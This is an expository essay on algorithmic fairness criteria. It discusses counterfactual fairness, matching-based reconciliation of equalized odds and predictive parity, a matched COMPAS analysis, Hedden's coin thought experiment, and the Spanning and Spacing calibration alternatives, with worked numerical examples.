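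Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects the equivalence. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, agrees that it implies statistical parity in the simplest diagram, where the predictor uses only background factors unrelated to the protected characteristic. It does not imply parity in general. The tool that uses the mother's race is a counterexample, since it labels two-thirds of one group and one-sixth of the other.

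The reverse implication fails even in the simplest setting. Suppose a university adjusts each applicant's test score for the average and spread of scores in their own group. The adjusted scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so admitting everyone above a fixed adjusted score satisfies statistical parity. But this does not determine how a particular applicant would have scored as a member of the other group. Suppose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an applicant scored 2. If people's actual and counterfactual scores are perfectly correlated, this applicant would also have scored 2 in the other group. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected score is 1, and if there is no correlation, it is 0. The university's rule is counterfactually fair only if the correlation is perfect, and the correlation cannot be estimated from data because nobody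 takes the test as a member of both groups.

A court could therefore check equalized odds from its records, but it could not confirm counterfactual fairness without untestable assumptions. It might still be able to show that a tool violates counterfactual fairness. If the conditions of Beigang's theorem hold, a tool that satisfies equalized odds or predictive parity cannot be counterfactually fair. In a model without confounding, unequal labelling rates are also enough to show a violation.

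Some philosophers doubt that the counterfactual question makes sense for traits like race. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue for more caution because the approach can require an incoherent theory of what social categories are. The insurance example assumes that changing a person's race would change their taste in cars and nothing else about them. If race consists partly in how other people have treated someone since birth, it is much less clear which person we should imagine after the change.

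### Causal relevance fairness

Even if the counterfactuals make sense, counterfactual fairness may forbid too much. Suppose that, without regard to sex, one university department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%. If three-quarters of men apply to the first department and three-quarters of women to the second, the university admits 50% of men and 30% of women. A woman who applied to the selective department might well have applied to the other one if she had been a man, and would then have had a better chance of admission. The university's admissions violate counterfactual fairness, although neither department treated her differently because she was a woman.

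In the third chapter of the thesis, Beigang develops causal relevance fairness, a relaxation of counterfactual fairness that they consider closer to philosophical theories of discrimination. The admissions case suggests why someone might want such a relaxation, since it is doubtful that either department discriminated against anyone in the sense Beigang uses in their first article.

Another way to weaken counterfactual fairness is to let a protected characteristic influence predictions along some causal paths but not others. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses this idea to arrange fairness criteria on a spectrum. A designer who treats every path as legitimate gets predictive parity, and allowing fewer paths leads towards statistical parity. In the admissions case, the path through choice of department might be acceptable, while in the policing case the path through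 surveillance presumably would not be. The causal model can identify these paths, but deciding which ones to allow still requires a moral or legal argument.

Causal relevance fairness relaxes counterfactual fairness, so every predictor that satisfies the stricter criterion also satisfies the relaxed one, and others may too. The impossibility theorem for counterfactual fairness therefore does not automatically apply to causal relevance fairness, because one of these other predictors might also satisfy equalized odds or predictive parity. How many more predictors qualify depends on which effects of a protected characteristic the relaxed criterion allows. If it allowed the effect of heavier policing, the perfect tool in the table could satisfy it, but it would then also allow the bias that counterfactual fairness was meant to remove.

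### What other combinations are possible?

Defrance and De Bie, in *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (2025), look for sets of criteria that a predictor can satisfy together. A set is maximal if adding any other criterion from their list would make the set impossible to satisfy. They treat the two parts of equalized odds, equal detection rates and equal false positive rates, as separate criteria, and do the same with the high-risk and low-risk halves of predictive parity.

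When the criteria are split, the cautious tool in the policing example satisfies half of equalized odds and half of predictive parity, though it violates both as wholes. Its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and every high-risk label is correct. It meets these conditions along with counterfactual fairness and statistical parity, even though one group's base rate is twice the other's. It fails the remaining halves because it misses half the rearrests in group a and none in group b. If a high-risk label means jail, a court might accept that, since nobody receives the label wrongly. A clinic screening for a serious illness probably would not, because all the missed cases would be in one group.

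Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, are more pessimistic about lists of criteria. They prove that no finite checklist can certify fairness, because if the data for two groups differ at all, some further criterion will detect the difference. Suppose half the defendants in one group have no previous convictions and half have two, while everyone in the other group has one. Both groups average one conviction, so comparing averages shows no difference, but comparing the share of people with two or more shows 50% in one group and none in the other.

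Their proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector, δ, and each criterion as a direction. A predictor satisfies a criterion when δ has no component in that direction. If the groups differ, δ is not zero, so the predictor fails any criterion that points along δ, even if it satisfies every criterion on the checklist. Adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that can remain undetected, but under the theorem's assumptions no finite number eliminates it. Unlike the older impossibility results, this one applies even when the base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola also derive those older results, including the two conflicts with statistical parity that the policing example relies on.

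The Pokémon Theorem is less damaging to fairness criteria than its authors suggest, because it counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation. Many such differences are harmless. If members of one group own more red cars, some criterion will detect this, but an insurer that ignores the colour of cars has done nothing wrong. A checklist of criteria fails in a morally important way only if it misses a difference that someone has reason to complain about, and the theorem does not distinguish those differences from the rest.

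## Does comparing similar people across groups resolve the conflict?

Beigang's causal impossibility theorem adds to the conflicts among fairness criteria, but their work on matching uses causal ideas to remove the best-known one, between equalized odds and predictive parity. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) keeps both criteria and changes which people they compare. Most responses to the conflict instead choose between the criteria. Some philosophers drop one altogether, while others choose by context. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) favours equal false positive rates for detention decisions, suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and calls for scores with a consistent meaning when a doctor applies one threshold to everybody.

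### Why overall error rates can mislead

Suppose courts in two counties treat youth as evidence of guilt in violent crimes, because young people commit more of them. Christians tend to be younger than Muslims in the first county and older in the second. Innocent Christians are then more likely than innocent Muslims to be convicted in the first county, and less likely in the second. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) adapt this case from Beigang in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*. By the standard of equalized odds, the same procedure is biased against Christians in the first county and against Muslims in the second, although nobody's religion affects their verdict. Relying on age may be unfair to young people, but that objection is separate from religious bias.

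Matching is a standard way to handle such differences when researchers cannot run a randomized experiment. If the patients who took a drug were younger than those who did not, a researcher can compare only patients of similar ages. In a fairness test, the protected characteristic takes the place of the drug. Comparing Christians and Muslims of the same age would remove the gap in false convictions in both counties.

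Matching can also expose bias that overall rates hide. Di Bello and colleagues describe a jury that convicts Black defendants more readily, in a system where prosecutors bring weak cases against Black people but only strong ones against white people. As an invented example, suppose 100 innocent white defendants all face fairly strong evidence, and the jury convicts 20 of them. Of 100 innocent Black defendants, 50 face equally strong evidence, and the jury convicts 20 of those. The other 50 face very weak evidence, and the jury acquits them all. The false positive rate is 20% for both groups overall, but among defendants who faced equally strong evidence, it is 40% for Black people and 20% for white people.

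### A worked example

Beigang modifies both criteria to compare matched groups. Equalized odds now requires these groups to have equal error rates, and predictive parity requires a label to be right equally often in each group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the proposal as comparing pairs of people who are similar in every respect except the protected characteristic.

A hypothetical tool labels anyone with several previous convictions high-risk. In group A, 60 of 100 people have several convictions, and in group B, 30 of 100 do. In both groups, 60% of the people with several convictions reoffend, and so do 20% of the rest. The tool fully satisfies predictive parity, but it wrongly labels as high-risk 24 of the 56 people in group A who do not reoffend, and only 12 of the 68 in group B.

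Matching the groups on previous convictions leaves 30 people with several convictions and 40 others in each. Each matched group contains 26 people who reoffend and 44 who do not, and the tool wrongly labels 12 of those 44. The last two rows of the table show what happens if people in group B reoffend less often than people in group A with similar records.

| Comparison | Group | People | Base rate | High-risk people who reoffend | Low-risk people who reoffend | False positive rate | False negative rate |
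|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | A | 100 | 44% | 60% | 20% | 43% | 18% |
| Everyone | B | 100 | 32% | 60% | 20% | 18% | 44% |
| Matched | A | 70 | 37% | 60% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Matched | B | 70 | 37% | 60% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Matched, but B reoffends less | A | 70 | 37% | 60% | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Matched, but B reoffends less | B | 70 | 27% | 50% | 10% | 29% | 21% |

The tool and its predictions are the same throughout. In the first comparison, group A's higher false positive rate came entirely from its larger share of people with several convictions. The tool treated people with similar records alike, regardless of group.

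The modified criteria agree here because matching has made the base rates equal. Write p for the base rate, f for the share of people labelled high-risk, v for the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and w for the share of low-risk people who reoffend. Since everyone has one label or the other,

p = f × v + (1 − f) × w, so f = (p − w)/(v − w)

If two groups have the same base rate and the tool satisfies predictive parity, then p, v and w are the same in both groups, and f must be too. Each combination of label and outcome is then equally common in the two groups, so the error rates are equal. The converse also holds, so when base rates are equal, any tool whose labels carry some information satisfies predictive parity in full if and only if it satisfies equalized odds.

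*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) attributes to Beigang the stronger claim that, under ideal matching, an unfair system would fail both tests to the same extent. Such a system does fail both tests, but not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose the tool also labels 10 of the 40 matched people in group A with few convictions high-risk, and 2 of those 10 reoffend. Now only 50% of the people labelled high-risk in group A reoffend, compared with 60% in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The false positive rate is 45% in group A and 27% in group B, a gap of 18 points, and the false negative rates differ by 8 points. Both criteria can be used to detect that the tool treats the groups differently, but they don't provide a common measure of how serious the difference is.

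### When matched groups still differ

In the last two rows of the table, the groups have the same mix of previous convictions but base rates of 37% and 27%. The original impossibility result therefore applies to the matched groups, and no imperfect tool can satisfy both criteria for them.

The base rates might still differ because the matching left out a feature. If people in group B are older, and older people reoffend less, matching on age as well could make the base rates equal. But further matching won't help if the police watch group A more closely, because two people who are alike in everything else will still face different chances of rearrest. Matching reconciles the criteria only if people with the same chosen features have the same chance of the recorded outcome, whichever group they belong to.

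An auditor could avoid this problem by selecting records until the base rates are equal, but that would defeat the purpose. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a warning from Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalize base rates. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they used data from audit studies, which test employers directly, typically with applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Matching is less arbitrary because it balances background features and leaves the outcomes as they are, but it equalizes groups only in the data. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues for making fairness possible by eliminating the inequalities that feed into decisions.

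### Which features should match?

Matching people on too few features leaves innocent differences, such as age, in the comparison, while matching on too many can hide the effects of injustice. Previous convictions are a difficult case because they help predict reoffending but also depend on whom the police arrest.

Suppose the police catch half of all offences in group A and a quarter in group B. After four offences, someone in group A will typically have two convictions and someone in group B will have one. A tool that labels people high-risk at two convictions would label only the person in group A. Matching on convictions would pair that person with someone in group B who has committed about eight offences. If both continue as before, the police will rearrest them about equally often, so the tool could satisfy both modified criteria. It would still label people in group A high-risk when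 people in group B who had committed the same offences would be labelled low-risk.

Honenberger and colleagues give the same warning about real data. If racial profiling affects the number or type of someone's prior charges, matching people on those charges will underestimate unfairness.

Di Bello and colleagues raise a similar problem about income. A court might treat low household income and childhood exposure to violence as evidence of guilt. It would judge people with the same income and exposure alike, whatever their race, so it would pass a test that matched defendants on those features. But if discrimination has lowered the incomes of minority families, an innocent minority defendant can reasonably complain that they would have been less likely to face a wrongful conviction if they had not belonged to a minority.

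Their alternative, causal equal protection, asks how the risk of error depends on group membership itself. If A is group membership, Y = 0 means innocent and C = 1 means convicted, it requires the following risk to be the same for every group a:

P(C = 1 | do(A = a), do(Y = 0))

The operator "do" means "set to", like the arrow in the formula for counterfactual fairness. Fixing Y excludes any effect group membership has through guilt itself. In the two-county case, religion makes no difference to the risk, so those courts pass, while the court that relies on income fails. The principle does not require choosing which features to match, but it needs a causal model of how race affects people's lives, which may be just as hard to agree on. Di Bello and colleagues also restrict their argument to criminal trials, where there is already a fact about whether the defendant is guilty, whereas a tool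 like COMPAS predicts something that has not happened yet.

Philosophers who doubt that anyone can imagine changing only a person's race have a similar objection to matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that matching requires defining race separately from the traits correlated with it. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann doubt that social categories can be defined this way. In their example, people steer men towards mathematics and women away from it, so having studied mathematics is part of what it is to be male. If they are right, matching men and women by degree subject removes part of the difference it was supposed to isolate. Naftali Weinberger defends the causal approach by focusing on the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker responds to. An auditor could then test whether changing an applicant's name changes the result, without imagining the same person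 with a different race. This is easier to answer, but the test doesn't show how race affected the rest of the application.

### A test on COMPAS records

At the end of his thesis, Beigang applies its criteria to a popular tool for predicting reoffending. Honenberger and colleagues separately tested matching, using 8,732 COMPAS records of African-American and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They counted a risk score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and compared these predictions with what defendants did over the next two years.

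They divided defendants into 18 types by sex, three age bands, and number of previous convictions (none, one, or more than one). To match defendants facing theft-related charges, they added randomly chosen records from whichever racial group had too few people of a given type. For battery charges, they also tried deleting records from the group that had too many. They measured the equalized-odds gap as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates, and the predictive-parity gap for high-risk labels only.

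| Records | Number | Equalized-odds gap | Predictive-parity gap | Distance between the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charges, unmatched | 8,732 | 0.423 | 0.051 | 0.373 |
| Theft-related, unmatched | 1,105 | 0.296 | 0.035 | 0.261 |
| Theft-related, matched by adding records | 1,458 | 0.171 | 0.040 | 0.131 |
| Battery, unmatched | 1,366 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 0.276 |
| Battery, matched by deleting records | 1,052 | 0.245 | 0.045 | 0.200 |

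For theft-related charges, matching roughly halved the distance between the two gaps, almost entirely by reducing the equalized-odds gap. The predictive-parity gap rose slightly, but this could easily be due to chance because the unmatched set has fewer than 400 white defendants. Age probably explains some of the improvement. Before matching, 45% of African-American defendants in this set were under 25, compared with 25% of white defendants. A tool that rates young people as riskier would therefore produce unequal error rates even if it treated both races alike.

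The remaining gaps are harder to interpret. African-American defendants who did not reoffend were still more likely to be labeled high-risk in every matched set, which Honenberger and colleagues take as stronger evidence that COMPAS is unfair by the standard of equalized odds. But their categories are broad enough to match someone with two previous convictions to someone with ten, so part of the gap may reflect differences within categories. Hidden variables could also contribute. If poverty affects reoffending and is correlated with race, the matched records cannot show whether the remaining gap is due to race or poverty.

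The matching procedure can also distort the results. In one set of randomly chosen matched pairs, only 20% of defendants had more than one previous conviction, compared with 51% in the full data, and some records appeared up to seven times. Honenberger and colleagues advise against using that set. Even for the better sets, they do not know how much the smaller gaps are due to a fairer comparison and how much to bias from the matching. The results support Beigang's idea that differences in background features contribute to the conflict, but they do not show that matching removes the conflict in practice.

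### Are these criteria needed at all?

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) argues that fairness requires neither equalized odds nor predictive parity for yes-or-no labels. In his thought experiment, everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better, so it seems perfectly fair.

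Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. Yet in room A the false positive rate is 30%, the false negative rate is 10%, and 75% of heads predictions are correct, while in room B the figures are 40%, 40% and 60%. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict.

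Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this example counts against all of them except calibration within groups. That criterion requires that, among people in each group with a given score, the share who have the predicted property equals that score. Hedden accepts that violating the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness, but denies that it is unfair in itself.

Matching would often lead to the same verdict on the algorithm. If some people in one room had coins identical to those of people in the other, comparing these people would give equal expected error rates and predictive values. In Hedden's example, however, no coin in one room has a counterpart in the other, so nobody can be matched. Auditors of real tools face a milder version of this problem when one group has few people with a particular combination of features. They must then either leave people out or accept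 looser matches.

Hedden concedes that rooms are unlike races, because rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect which coins people get. He thinks this does not matter, because a single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require the criterion. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, are sympathetic to the objection that the example differs in kind from real prediction, where nobody knows a defendant's objective chance of reoffending. Beigang's case of age and religion is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it involves a protected characteristic and ordinary evidence. The unequal error rates in his case still do not seem to show religious bias.

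Calibration also has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hu argues that a score that isn't perfectly accurate can be calibrated for Black and white people without being calibrated for all the other groups they belong to. A score of 0.6 might correspond to a 60% risk for both races but to 50% for younger people and 70% for older people. The score would then not mean the same thing for every group.

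### Weakening calibration instead

Nielsen and Stewart take the opposite approach to Hedden, keeping equalized odds and weakening calibration. They also dispute how Beigang states the original conflict. They say that, for tools that give scores, his versions of equalized odds and predictive parity differ from those in the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, and can both hold even when base rates are unequal and scores are imperfect. In their counterexample, everyone who has the predicted property scores 0.8 and everyone else scores 0.75. The correction is right but narrow, because anyone who knew how to read these scores could predict every outcome. When people with different outcomes share a score, the conflict returns if base rates are unequal.

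Their proposed replacement for calibration, Spanning, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores the tool gives members of that group. If 25% of a group reoffend and everyone in it scores above 0.25, the tool overestimates the group's risk and violates Spanning.

One of their examples shows that a tool can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds when base rates differ. Two of the three people in one group and two of the four in another have the predicted property. The tool gives a score of 1 to one person with the property in each group, and 0 to everyone else. The false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 50% in both groups, and the base rates of 67% and 50% lie between 0 and 1. But a score of 0 means something different in each group, since half the people with that score in the first group have the property, compared with a third in the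 second.

Spanning is a very weak requirement for tools that give yes-or-no labels. Any such tool satisfies it by labeling at least one person high-risk and one person low-risk in each group, however bad its predictions are. Nielsen and Stewart propose spanning only as a necessary condition, and reply that a tool that assigned labels carelessly would probably violate equalized odds. But then nearly all of the constraint comes from equalized odds, and a judge has little assurance about what a label means.

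Benjamin Eva suggests a stricter alternative called Spacing, which requires a group's average score to be within some threshold of its base rate. A threshold of 0.1 would reject the tool in the example, whose average scores are 0.33 and 0.25 for groups with base rates of 0.67 and 0.50. In their reply, *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) object that Eva has not said how to choose the threshold. A loose threshold permits substantial bias, while a threshold of zero conflicts with equalized odds whenever base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.
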